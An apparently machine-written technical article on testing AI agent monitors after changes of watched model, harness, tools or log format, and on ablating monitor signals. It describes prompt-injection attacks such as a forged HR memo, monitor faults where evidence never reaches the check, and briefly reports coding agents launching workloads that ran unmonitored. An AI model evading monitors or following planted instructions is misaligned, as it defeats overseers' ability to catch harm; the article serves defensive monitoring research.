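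The watched model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. Swapping the monitor model from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the smaller Qwen3-8B, without tuning the system for either, cut safe success on one benchmark by more than 78%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-8B's shorter context window and weaker judgement over long runs, which often led it to block harmless actions. They then tuned the Qwen3-8B system using either a guide derived with the DeepSeek monitor or one derived with Qwen3-8B itself. The DeepSeek guide gave substantially lower safe success than the Qwen3-8B guide on two of the three benchmarks and similar safe success on the third.

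Their explanation is that the stronger monitor could trace an injected instruction through a long run, so improving the monitor's own instructions helped. Qwen3-8B gained more from fixed rules that filtered actions and from feedback that helped the agent recover. The third benchmark's tasks are shorter and simpler, and the same advice seems to work for both monitors there.

The evidence is limited. One of the two benchmarks with a large drop has only 17 cases, and the researchers used three of them for tuning. They moved the guide only from a stronger monitor to a weaker one. Safe success falls both when the monitor misses an attack and when it blocks honest work, so a drop alone doesn't show which happened. Still, a company that switches to a cheaper monitor should expect to revise the prompt and choose the threshold again. Old logs are enough to compare how two monitors score runs. If the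 monitor can block actions, the company also needs live tests, because a run may go differently after a block.

### The next release from the same developer

Many tests of new models hold out a model from another developer. But a company that buys its agent from one vendor will more often move to that vendor's next release than switch vendors. New releases may come several times a year, on the vendor's schedule, and on the first day nobody has labelled examples of the new model misbehaving. For most users, the successor is therefore the most important new model to test.

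It isn't obvious whether a monitor transfers more easily to a model's successor than to a model from another family. Luo and Gowda's classifier transferred far better within the Qwen family, but the two Qwen models were different sizes of the same generation. A successor may write in a familiar style but avoid the clumsy mistakes that made its predecessor easy to catch, and it may put less of its reasoning into words. A monitor that works on a model from another family could therefore fail on the successor, or the reverse.

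Splitting the data by release date imitates upgrading to a new model. The developer builds the monitor, including its prompt, threshold and labelling rules, using only models released before a cut-off date, then tests it only on later ones. Leaving out one model at random is less realistic. If a vendor released models A, B and C in that order, a random split might train the monitor on A and C and test it on B, but nobody had runs from C when B came out.

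The developer can then repeat the test at each release, first training on A and testing on B, then training on A and B and testing on C. Suppose the monitor scores 0.91 on B and 0.84 on C, while the within-target controls score 0.94 and 0.93. The transfer gap has grown from 0.03 to 0.09. Two releases can't establish a trend, but a widening gap is a reason to check the next release before relying on the monitor. Training on A alone and testing on C would show how much performance the developer would lose by leaving the monitor unchanged through two upgrades.

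The monitor model's release date also matters, because a monitor model released after B may have been trained on text that B wrote or on reports of how B fails. A faithful reconstruction would use a monitor model that was available when B came out.

The runs published with *OpenClawBench* already allow a rough version of this test. They include one Qwen3.5 model and two Qwen3.6 models, so a researcher could train a monitor on the Qwen3.5 runs and test it on the Qwen3.6 runs. But the Qwen3.6 models are also three to four times as large, so a drop in the monitor's performance could come from their size rather than their generation.

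## Testing on new hosts: harnesses, tools and logs

A monitor's inputs can change even when the task and the watched model stay the same. Suppose the payments agent goes on paying invoices with the same model but moves to a new harness. The two hosts might record the same payment like this:

| Part of the record | Old host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | pay_supplier | run_script |
| Account number | In its own field | Somewhere in the text of the script |
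| Tool output | "Paid" | The bank's full response, cut off at a fixed length |
| Permission | A person approves each large payment | A person approves the script tool once per session |
| Reasoning | Full text | A summary |
| Work by helper agents | In the same log | In separate logs |

A rule that compares the account with the supplier's record will find no account field, so it will flag every payment or none, depending on how its developer handled missing values. A prompted monitor can read the script, but it may miss a planted instruction if the host cut off that part of the output. A probe reads the model's activations instead of the log, but these can change too, because the new host gives the model a different system prompt and tool descriptions.

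Mistakes in reading a log are easy to miss because the monitor still produces scores. Abbasi and colleagues found such mistakes in an earlier version of their study. Their software used an identifier to match each tool call with its output. The identifier was blank in Gemini runs and repeated in some GPT runs, so the software matched some calls with the wrong output. It also cut outputs off at 2,000 characters. Fixing these problems changed the recorded outputs in 413 of the 2,686 runs (15%) in their main test set.

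A new host can also change what the agent does. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the harness, rather than the model, determines which actions are available, who may take them and when a run ends. A monitor's score could therefore fall on a new host because the same behaviour looks different in the log, or because the agent behaves differently.

To separate these effects, the company can convert its old logs to the new format and have the monitor score both versions. The behaviour in each pair is identical, so any difference in scores comes from the format. Suppose the AUROC is 0.92 on the old logs, 0.86 on the converted ones and 0.80 on live runs from the new host. The format then accounts for a drop of 0.06, and the other 0.06 comes from changed behaviour or from features of the new log that the conversion didn't reproduce.

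### When the tools are new

Abbasi and colleagues measured one kind of host change, the arrival of unfamiliar tools, by computing

tool coverage = test calls to tools that also appear in training ÷ all test calls

Tool coverage is the share of calls that go to known tools, and a tool counts as known only if it appears in the normal training runs. If the payments agent makes 1,000 calls on the new host and 300 go to run_script, which the old host didn't have, tool coverage is 70%.

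The company can compute coverage on the first day, since it needs no labels. But coverage depends only on tool names, so a renamed tool counts as new even if it works as before, and a tool called "search" counts as known even if the new version searches something else. If only a tool's name has changed, the company can map the new name to the old one, but that won't work when one script tool replaces six payment tools.

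The synthetic AgentDrift runs use 103 tools in five domains: email, banking, web, coding and medicine. Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of the tool names from their detectors at test time, which lowered coverage but left everything else in the runs unchanged, including the tasks and the agent's behaviour.

Three of their detectors are useful to compare. The behavioural detector computes a weighted sum of ten features, such as the number of calls, how often the agent repeats a tool and the average length of the outputs. The combined detector adds a count for each known tool. The sequence detector is a small neural network that takes the tool names in order and the same ten features as input. It gives every unfamiliar tool the same "unknown" code.

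| Detector | AUROC, every tool known | AUROC, no tool known |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Sequence, trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 |

The sequence detector was the best of the first three and the behavioural detector the worst when every tool was known, but the order reversed when no tool was known. The combined detector's score fell gradually, to 0.853 at 78% coverage, 0.825 at 48% and 0.800 at 23%. By the time about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, it no longer outperformed the behavioural detector.

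The behavioural detector's score stays the same because hiding tool names doesn't affect its inputs. A real change of host might affect them, because two of the detector's features depend on how many calls go to tools whose names contain words such as "send", "delete" or "transfer". If a harness replaced a transfer tool with run_script, those features would change.

### Inputs that training never reached

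It isn't obvious why the combined detector should do worse than the behavioural one when it has all the same behavioural features. Before it converts the result to a probability, its score is

score = behavioural part + tool part + constant

If a run contains no known tools, all its tool counts are zero. The tool part of the combined detector's score is then the same for every such run, so the ranking depends only on the behavioural part. But the combined detector learned its behavioural weights alongside the tool counts. If attacked runs in training make more transfers, for example, it may put most of the weight on the count for the transfer tool and little on the general feature for calls that send or change something. It then loses most of that evidence when the transfer tool is absent. The behavioural detector was trained without tool counts, so it learned to use the general feature.

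The constant tool part also pushes good runs, as well as bad ones, over a threshold chosen on the training data. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole domains, it added 1.65 to 1.90 to every score, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven compared with an average training run.

The problem is worse for the sequence detector. It represents each tool by a list of 32 numbers that it learns in training, with one list shared by all unknown tools. No training run contained an unknown tool, so the detector never learned how that list should affect a score. On a host where every tool is new, it uses this untrained list at every step.

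Dropout deals with this by hiding some inputs during training. For the sequence detector, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the unknown code 20% of the time. For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training data with all the tool counts set to zero. Both detectors had to learn to score runs without the tool names. As the table shows, dropout raised the sequence detector's score from 0.674 to 0.794 when no tools were known, and didn't lower its score with familiar tools.

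Results were similar on tools that really were new. Holding out a whole AgentDrift domain also holds out all its tools, which reduces coverage to zero. Averaged over the five held-out domains, the behavioural detector scored 0.84, the combined detector 0.80 and the sequence detector 0.69. Dropout raised the sequence detector's score to 0.81 and brought the combined detector almost level with the behavioural one.

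Even with dropout, neither detector did better than the behavioural one on completely unfamiliar tools. A sequence detector trained with dropout looks like the better choice if the company expects to keep most of its tools after the upgrade, but leaving tool names out may work better if the new host replaces them all. Completely separate sets of tools are an extreme case, though. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one group of tasks at a time in AgentDojo, the combined detector didn't consistently do worse than the behavioural one.

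Another remedy is to treat a tool's name as text. One of the other detectors converts each step, including the tool name, arguments and output, into a numerical summary of its meaning, so it can process names it has not seen before. It scored between 0.904 and 0.959 on the held-out domains. However, AgentDrift's attacked and normal runs use different wording, so the detector may have succeeded by using the wording of the outputs rather than information about what the new tools do.

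Prompted monitors also use the meaning of tool names. On AgentDrift, hiding every tool name lowered the AUROC of Meta's AlignmentCheck prompt, running on Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.856 to 0.765. Abbasi and colleagues had predicted a change of less than 0.05. So a host with uninformative tool names could weaken even a monitor that has no training data to overfit.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a much bigger change. Only 7 of its 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, tool coverage is 7.5%, and 70% of the runs in the main test set contain no tool from the detectors' training data. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored near chance in this test. But the same designs did much better when trained on AgentDojo, and AlignmentCheck scored 0.93 without training on either benchmark.

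Low coverage can't be the whole explanation. The behavioural detector scored no worse when Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names, and its score didn't clearly change in any held-out AgentDrift domain, yet it scored only 0.48 on AgentDojo. The detectors that read text also failed, even though they had no untrained tool input. Dropout may help with new tool names, but there is little reason to expect it to make a detector work despite the other differences between these benchmarks.

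AlignmentCheck may have done better because it compares the agent's actions with the user's request, a test that makes sense whatever the tools are. It reads tool names and arguments but not tool outputs, so the planted instruction never reaches it, and changes in the length or format of outputs don't affect it. Abbasi and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but say that their design can't establish it. Meta's earlier use of AgentDojo may also have helped.

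The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the host, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than their tools. The result gives the payments company reason not to rely on a detector that someone else has validated on a public benchmark, but it can't be used to predict how much worse a detector would perform if the company changed only its harness.

### Evidence that never reaches the monitor

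A monitor can also fail because evidence is lost before the system acts on it. This happened in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to AI applications. A detector correctly flagged forbidden text in an output, but the software didn't use that result when deciding whether to block, so the output went through.

Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, looked for such faults in public repairs to AI software. Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of projects and sorted them by the first connection that failed.

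| What went wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was in a part of the record that the monitor didn't use | A forbidden tool call sat inside a larger message, but only the outer message carried the "pending" label that the monitor required | 5 |
| The monitor's result didn't lead to the right action | The NeMo Guardrails fault | 5 |
| The record had two versions of an event and the monitor used the wrong one | A text field looked harmless while a structured field held the tool call | 4 |
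| The software accepted a new kind of input that the monitor didn't inspect | The monitor checked text messages but not images or text that arrived in a stream | 4 |

In 14 of the cases, the fault affected a point where the software should have enforced a rule, for example by blocking an output or pausing for a person's approval. In the others, it affected evidence for later checks or logs.

Liao's method for confirming a fault, the canary contract, also works as a routine test. A canary is a harmless marker that the monitor should recognise, such as a made-up password or the name of a banned tool. The tester puts it only in the part of the record that changed, then checks whether the monitor received it and whether the right action followed. Liao ran each canary on the software just before and just after a repair, and counted a case only if the canary failed before the repair and succeeded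 after it.

The payments company could use a fake account number that its monitor should always flag. In a test environment with no real money, it has the agent pay that account through run_script. The number must appear only in the script, because if it also appeared in an email, the monitor might find it there and the test would pass even if the monitor never received any scripts. The company checks that the number is in the monitor's input, that an alert follows and that the alert reaches a person. It also makes an ordinary payment, which should raise no alert.

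It is worth checking both the monitor's input and the resulting action. When Liao compared different kinds of test on five of the cases, ordinary tests of whether the application worked passed in all five. Checking only whether the monitor could see the canary wasn't enough to catch the NeMo Guardrails fault or one in another toolkit, Haystack, because both failures came after detection.

These cases don't show how common such faults are, because Liao chose ones that were practical to reproduce. In a later search of 300 recently closed proposals for code changes, Liao found 27 that matched the search terms, confirmed one fault and was still trying to reproduce three others. None of the 18 cases shows that an update broke a monitor that used to work, because Liao compared each faulty version only with its repair. In eight of them, the software had begun to support a new kind of input that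 the existing safety policy didn't yet cover.

A canary test also helps to interpret a poor transfer result. If the new host never sends scripts to the monitor, retraining the monitor on that host may not help, so the within-target control could score badly too. Without a canary test, evaluators could wrongly conclude that the agent's behaviour contains no useful signal, when the scripts are missing from the monitor's input.

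Canaries test only the paths that someone thinks to check, so the company also needs an independent record of what the agent did. Liu, Guo and colleagues record tool calls, resource access and messages in their audits, using channels that the agents can't influence. The payments company could compare its monitor's input with the bank's own list of payments. If the bank lists 1,000 payments and the monitor received 940, even a perfect monitor would catch only about 94% of the bad ones, assuming bad payments are as likely to be missing as good ones.

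The missing activity may also belong to a program that the agent started. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes OpenAI's report that some workloads its agents launched ran without a monitor. The payments company could test for this by having the agent start a second process and placing a canary in that process's actions.

### Crossing hosts with models

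Researchers can separate the effect of a host from the effect of a model by running every model on every host. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) did this with four harnesses and five models to measure how often agents did something unsafe. It didn't test monitors, but a study that does could use the same design.

Adding attacks to 76 office tasks produced 328 test cases. In one, the agent has to combine four policy documents into a staff manual. An extra memo, which falsely claims the HR department's authority, is meant to get the agent to put invented personal data into the manual or an email. Other attacks arrive through the user's message, a web page, stored memory, a tool service or a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that the agent can load.

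Each of the 20 combinations ran all 328 cases once, with a fresh container for each case. The task, attack content, files and rules for judging a run stayed the same. The researchers changed only what each harness needed to work, such as file paths, message and session formats, the handling of permission prompts and the export of records. *HarnessSafe* similarly tests attacks that persist in an agent's stored state, keeping the attacker's entry point, the trigger and the definition of a violation the same on every harness.

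The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent took or attempted a forbidden action, as defined in advance for each case.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 64.6 | 79.3 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 51.2 |
| OpenClaw | 65.5 | 83.2 | 77.4 | 58.2 | 46.3 |
| Claude Code | 66.5 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 61.6 | 46.3 |
| Codex | 66.5 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 65.9 | 51.2 |

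The harnesses differ by only 5 points when averaged over the models (66% to 71%), while the models differ by 35 points when averaged over the harnesses (49% to 83%). But changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's result by less than 2 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by more than 13, so a company that tested a new harness only with GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the choice of harness hardly matters. Each combination of model and harness ran each case only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the difference for DeepSeek is probably too large for that.

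Differences between harnesses are harder to interpret without a complete grid, in which every model runs on every harness. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tests 14 model-harness pairs across three harnesses. Agents completed the task but did something unsafe in 59% of runs on OpenClaw, 43% on Hermes and 38% on Nanobot. Because 14 isn't divisible by three, the harnesses can't all have run the same set of models, so these figures partly reflect which models ran on each. In Zhou and colleagues' complete grid, OpenClaw had slightly fewer unsafe runs than Hermes. The two benchmarks use different attacks and count unsafe runs differently, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

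The grid also shows that a host can affect the evidence available for judging a run. Zhou and colleagues left 128 of the 6,560 runs without a safety verdict, mostly because the software failed to export the agent's files. Claude Code accounted for 61 of these. With Qwen3.7-Plus, Claude Code and OpenClaw each had 152 unsafe runs, so they tie in the table. Excluding runs without a verdict, 22 for Claude Code and 9 for OpenClaw, raises their unsafe shares to 49.7% and 47.6%. Counting those runs as safe would favour the host that has more of them.

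To turn this into a test of monitors, a researcher could train a monitor on runs from three harnesses, test it on the fourth, and repeat with each harness held out. For the within-target control, the researcher would train a second monitor on other runs from the held-out harness, keeping all the cases from each office task on the same side of the train-test split. Training on three hosts would also give the monitor some chance to learn which parts of a log are specific to a host.

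The labels would suit this purpose fairly well because the checks cover files, system changes and records from outside services as well as the agent's log, so a run can count as unsafe even if the log is missing the relevant event. The data also contains 1,397 safe runs in which the agent definitely encountered the attack. A monitor that only detects exposure to the attack, like the first probe in Sinha's study, would flag many of these runs.

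Such a test would still cover only particular versions of the harnesses, with particular converters. Zhou and colleagues had to convert the message formats of Claude Code and Codex to connect them to the five models, and they count these converters as part of the configuration. A company that runs Claude Code without a converter may get different logs. It should run its canaries and at least a small transfer test on the exact version it plans to use, with more than one model if it expects to change models.

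## How to remove a signal and read the result

A transfer test can show that a monitor does worse on a new host, but not which of its inputs is responsible. To find that out, the company can remove one signal at a time and compute

effect of a signal = performance with all signals − performance without it

If the payments monitor has an AUROC of 0.92 with every signal and 0.87 without the agent's reasoning, the effect of the reasoning is 0.05. A negative effect means the monitor does better without the signal.

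Different ways of removing a signal can give different answers. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods and finds that they differ in how they remove an input, what they measure afterwards and how they summarise the results. An ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

| Method | What it helps to find out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
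| Drop the signal and retrain | Whether a monitor of this kind needs the signal | Other signals can take its place |
| Mask it in the finished monitor | Whether this particular monitor uses it | The monitor may never have seen a masked input |
| Shuffle it between runs | The same | Shuffling creates combinations that never occur |
| Use it alone | How much it can do by itself | Some signals work only in combination |
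| Add signals one by one | What each adds to the ones before it | The result depends on the order |
| Edit one cue | Whether the score responds to that cue | It tests only cues that someone suspects |

### Retraining, masking and shuffling

Dropping a signal and retraining is the right test if the company is about to lose the signal, for example because the new host won't log full reasoning. But retraining produces a different monitor. If the original relies heavily on the order of the tool calls, a monitor retrained without it might learn nearly the same thing from timestamps, and the AUROC would hardly fall. The company could correctly conclude that it can do without the order of the calls, but not that the original monitor doesn't use it.

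Masking tests the original monitor by keeping its learned weights and replacing the signal with zero, an average or an "unknown" code. The replacement can be an input the monitor never learned to handle, as happened with the untrained tool code in Abbasi and colleagues' sequence detector. Zero can also be a meaningful value. If the signal is the number of failed tool calls, setting it to zero makes every run look as if no calls failed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on inputs with parts removed, as dropout does. This helps only if the company then uses the retrained monitor, because the results don't apply to the old one.

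Shuffling a signal gives each run the value from another run, so each value is realistic but its combination with the run's other values may not be. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy between patients produces records of pregnant men. In the payments data, a run with two tool calls could end up with the output length of a run with sixty.

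Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew how important each feature was. Five features had the same weight, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. When they shuffled one feature at a time to measure its importance, the correlated pair ranked above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. The ranking was correct for linear models. Shuffling a correlated feature created combinations that were missing from the training data, and the flexible models' erratic predictions on those combinations made the feature look more important than it was. A linear probe should therefore be less prone to this error than a neural network that uses the same signals.

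One remedy is to shuffle the signal only among similar runs, such as those with about the same number of tool calls, which avoids most of the impossible combinations. Another is to shuffle the signal in the training data and retrain, so that the new monitor is trained on the odd combinations and learns to treat the signal as noise. Like dropping a signal, both remedies make overlapping signals look less important.

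### Signals that overlap

Suppose a monitor uses two signals, the number of tool calls and the number of tokens the agent produced. Long runs have more of both, so the two signals carry almost the same information.

| Signals the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.81 |

Removing signal A lowers the monitor's score by 0.01, and so does removing signal B, but removing both lowers it by 0.31, which erases everything the monitor had learned. A company that removed one signal at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters much. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of signals together and then retrain the monitor.

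Testing each signal alone instead overstates their combined effect in this example. Each signal raises the AUROC by 0.30 over guessing, so the two gains add up to 0.60, almost twice the gain from using both. If the company adds the signals in sequence, whichever comes first is credited with 0.30 and the other with 0.01.

A signal can add little to a monitor and still predict well on its own. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts when an agent operating a desktop computer will fail its task. Using only the number of steps and output tokens, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.794. Adding signals of trouble, mostly from the agent's reasoning, such as how often it wrote phrases like "going in circles", raised this to 0.797. The gain of 0.003 makes the reasoning look almost useless, yet the rate of such phrases had an AUROC of 0.760 on its own. If the reasoning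 signals had been added first, they would have received most of the credit.

The **Shapley value** deals with order by averaging over all of it. For each possible order, the evaluator records how much performance rises when the signal joins the ones before it, and then takes the mean. In the example, A adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.01 when it comes second:

Shapley value of A = (0.30 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.155

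B also gets 0.155, and the two values add up to 0.31, the monitor's whole gain over guessing. With *d* signals, an exact calculation requires the performance of all 2^d combinations. The number of combinations grows from 4 for two signals to 256 for eight, so researchers usually estimate the average from a sample.

Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values are worth computing. Covert and colleagues favour them because removing one signal at a time ignores how signals interact. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that they require far more computation than dropping a signal and retraining, with little added benefit. It also disputes the claim that they reduce the effect of correlation between signals.

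Shapley values also don't show how much a monitor's score would fall if it lost a signal. Suppose a second monitor reads the account that the agent paid (signal C) and the account in the supplier's record (signal D). With either signal alone, its AUROC is 0.50. With both, it can compare the accounts, and its AUROC is 0.81. C adds nothing when it comes first and 0.31 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.155, the same as A's. But removing C lowers the AUROC by 0.31, while removing A from the first monitor lowers it by only 0.01. A company with only a few signals would do better to report the AUROC for every combination. With many signals, it can first group the ones that overlap, such as all measures of length, and remove each group as a whole.

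### Editing one cue

Removing a whole signal may not show which part of it the monitor depends on. The supplier's record contains its age, which is a shortcut in the company's staged attacks, and the account number, which the monitor should use. If the AUROC falls when the company removes the record, the loss of either could be the reason.

The company can instead take the staged attacks and change only the date the supplier was added, from yesterday to three years ago. If the monitor's scores fall from about 0.9 to about 0.2, it was relying on the date. The company should also make the reverse edit by giving old suppliers in honest runs a recent date, to see whether this causes false alerts. The new date must replace the old one everywhere, including in tool outputs and the agent's reasoning. Otherwise the monitor may react to the mismatch between dates.

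Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used an edit of this kind to study a model's activations. The model wrote one response and then read it twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Nadaf checked that the response tokens were identical in both cases, so any difference in the activations over those tokens must have come from the description of the speaker.

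### Prompted monitors

For a prompted monitor, the simplest ablation is to delete a field from the transcript. The monitor's instructions must change too, because a monitor told to read the agent's reasoning may treat missing reasoning as suspicious. Deletion can also leave text that no longer makes sense. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Similarly, a later step in a transcript may refer to a deleted plan.

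Replacing the field with neutral text of equal length preserves the transcript's format and length, but 400 words of filler in place of reasoning could look as if the agent were hiding something. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) test the effect of single words without artificial filler by averaging the model's predictions over the words that could plausibly appear in that place. This is harder for a whole field, since reasoning borrowed from another run may contradict the agent's actions, just as shuffling values between records can produce impossible combinations such as a pregnant man.

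No replacement is clearly neutral, so it makes sense to try several. If deleting the reasoning lowers the monitor's performance by 0.05 and two kinds of filler lower it by 0.04 and 0.06, the company can be fairly confident in the result. If the two fillers lower it by 0.01 and 0.15, the company is probably measuring the monitor's reaction to the filler. The company can also check the monitor's scores on honest runs. If those scores jump when the filler is added, the monitor is treating the filler as evidence.

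Text can also contain the same signal in more than one place. In an example from *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier rates the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive with full confidence, and removing any one word changes neither the rating nor the confidence. In the payments case, the account number may appear in the email, the reasoning and the tool call. Deleting only the email could then have no effect even if the monitor depends entirely on the number, so the company has to remove the number from all three.

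### Probes and random directions

A signal inside a model's activations is often a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the numbers in the vector. To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, the evaluator subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

A linear probe's score, before any squeezing, then becomes

w · h′ + b = w · h + b − (v · h)(w · v)

If the probe's weights w have no component along v, the last term is zero and removing v doesn't change the score. If v points exactly along w, every run gets the same score, b, and the AUROC is 0.5. This is true of any linear probe, so it shows nothing about what the probe detects. The company therefore has to find v without using w. For example, it could find the direction that separates runs with a planted instruction from clean runs, then remove it before running a probe meant to predict whether the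 agent will obey. If the probe fails, it was mostly detecting exposure to the instruction. The company can also retrain the probe on the edited activations to see whether other directions take over, as other features did when Fomin deleted suspected shortcuts.

Removing any direction might do some damage, so the experiment needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. Nadaf used such a control, though in an experiment that edited a monitored model rather than a probe. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, and Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed a small set of directions linked to reckless personas at every stage of the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%, so the drop can't be due merely to having fewer directions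 available.

Nadaf acknowledges that the control matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the activation they carried. In a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, a random direction carries on average 1/5,120 of the activation's squared length, while a direction chosen because it matters may carry far more. A better control would remove unrelated directions that carry a similar share. Nadaf also drew only one random set, and several draws would show how much the result varies.

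The timing of the removal also mattered. Removing the same directions after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Similarly, retraining a monitor without a signal and masking that signal in a finished monitor test different things, so the result of one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### Uncertainty and causes

Ablation effects are often small compared with the uncertainty in each score. In the *CURA* study, which had 361 tasks and 71 failures, adding a signal based on unexpected changes to the screen raised the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.828. The 95% intervals for the two scores, 0.745 to 0.857 and 0.775 to 0.877, overlap almost completely. But both monitors scored the same tasks, so Kumar and colleagues compared them on the same 10,000 random samples of those tasks and computed a p-value:

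p = (1 + number of samples in which the signal didn't help) ÷ (10,000 + 1)

The p-value was 0.043, so the signal failed to help in about 430 of the samples. The full monitor's lead over a simple count of output tokens was slightly larger, at 0.026, but its p-value was 0.101. This is probably because the token count ranks the runs quite differently, so the gap varies more from sample to sample. Even the 0.043 is weak evidence, because the researchers tested three additions and it wouldn't pass a Holm correction for that many tests. Resampling tasks also doesn't capture random variation from training. If the monitor's training has a random element, the company should retrain both versions several times and compare the averages.

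A clear effect shows that the monitor uses a signal, but that signal may not cause misbehaviour. The number of output tokens was the best single predictor of failure in *CURA*, but forcing the agent to write less wouldn't necessarily make it fail less often, because hard tasks probably lead to both long runs and failures. To test whether something causes misbehaviour, the company would have to change something about the agent and measure how it behaves, as Nadaf did by removing directions during fine-tuning. A small effect doesn't mean that a signal is unrelated to misbehaviour, because another signal may carry the same information.

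### Repeating the ablation in every held-out cell

An ablation on familiar data also can't distinguish a useful signal from a shortcut, since removing either lowers the score. The two come apart in new settings. The company should therefore train each reduced monitor on the source runs and test it in every held-out cell of the 24-cell design. Suppose it gets these AUROCs:

| Monitor | Source | New task | New model | New host |
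|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Without tool names | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Without reasoning text | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Including the reasoning raises the score by 0.06 on payroll but has no effect on the new host, perhaps because that host logs only a summary of it. Including the tool names lowers the score by 0.04 on the new host. A company that wanted a cheaper monitor and looked only at the source column would not see these effects, so it would keep the tool names and drop the reasoning.

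*CURA* reports a real case that may be similar. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt their monitor for a second, much weaker agent on the same tasks. Adding the other signals to length had raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.828 on the first agent, but lowered it from 0.784 to 0.768 on the second. The drop is small enough to be chance, and the monitor had only 113 successful runs from which to learn the second agent's normal behaviour, compared with 290 for the first. Because the researchers refitted the monitor, the result also doesn't show how well a monitor fitted to one agent works on another. It does suggest that a signal's value on one agent is a poor guide to its value on another.

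To find out why a signal hurts performance in a new cell, the company can repeat the ablation on the within-target control. If the control on a new host also does no better with tool names than without them, the names probably carry little useful information there, and the company can leave them out. If the control does worse without them, the names are informative but mean something different on the new host, so retraining the monitor may be better than removing them.

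Testing ten signals in seven groups of cells makes 70 comparisons, so the company needs to correct for chance findings here too. If it uses the held-out cells to choose its signals, it needs to test the final version on fresh data, such as the tax filings it set aside at the start.

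## What ablation has shown about behavioural signals and reasoning text

CURA, the monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer, has eight signals in four families. Kumar and colleagues tested these signals alone, in groups and all together. The watched agent attempted 361 tasks in applications such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor, and failed 71 of them. The last column gives the monitor's AUROC with each family added to the ones above it.

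| Family | What it measures | AUROC of its best signal alone | AUROC of the monitor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Output tokens and number of steps | 0.802 | 0.794 |
| Reasoning | Mainly how often the agent writes phrases such as "not working" | 0.760 | 0.797 |
| Step statistics | How unusual each step's duration, length and effect on the screen would be in a successful run | 0.788 | 0.803 |
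| Screen changes | How far the next screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs | 0.741 | 0.828 |

Going by the last column, screen changes matter most, and reasoning and step statistics hardly matter. But much of this ranking depends on the order of the signals, since one step statistic scores 0.788 alone. Output tokens score higher alone (0.802) than combined with steps (0.794). The monitor has to learn how much weight to give each signal, and with only 71 failures to learn from, it can do worse with two signals than with the better one alone.

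The full monitor's lead over a simple token count wasn't statistically significant, and it disappears in a stricter test. Kumar and colleagues used all 290 successful runs to define what a normal step and a normal screen change look like, then tested the monitor on the same runs. Successes that helped to define "normal" will tend to look normal, while failures don't get this advantage. When the researchers refitted these parts and chose the signals again within each fold of the cross-validation, the monitor's AUROC was 0.802, the same as for the token count, which needs no training. So there is little evidence that the other signals improve the final ranking.

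Adding six signals to the original eight lowered the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.811, a significant drop (p = 0.014). The new signals, such as the length of the agent's plan, came from before its first action. Many of the 14 signals overlap, and 71 failures is little data for learning 14 weights. The original eight may also have suited these particular runs.

A version with 12 signals and no direct measure of effort scored 0.808, but it may still depend on length, which can affect several of the remaining signals. The step statistics include the tokens produced at each step, and CURA takes the most unusual step in a run, which will tend to be more extreme in a run with more steps. The company in the payments example could test whether a monitor works without relying on length by comparing good and bad runs of about the same length.

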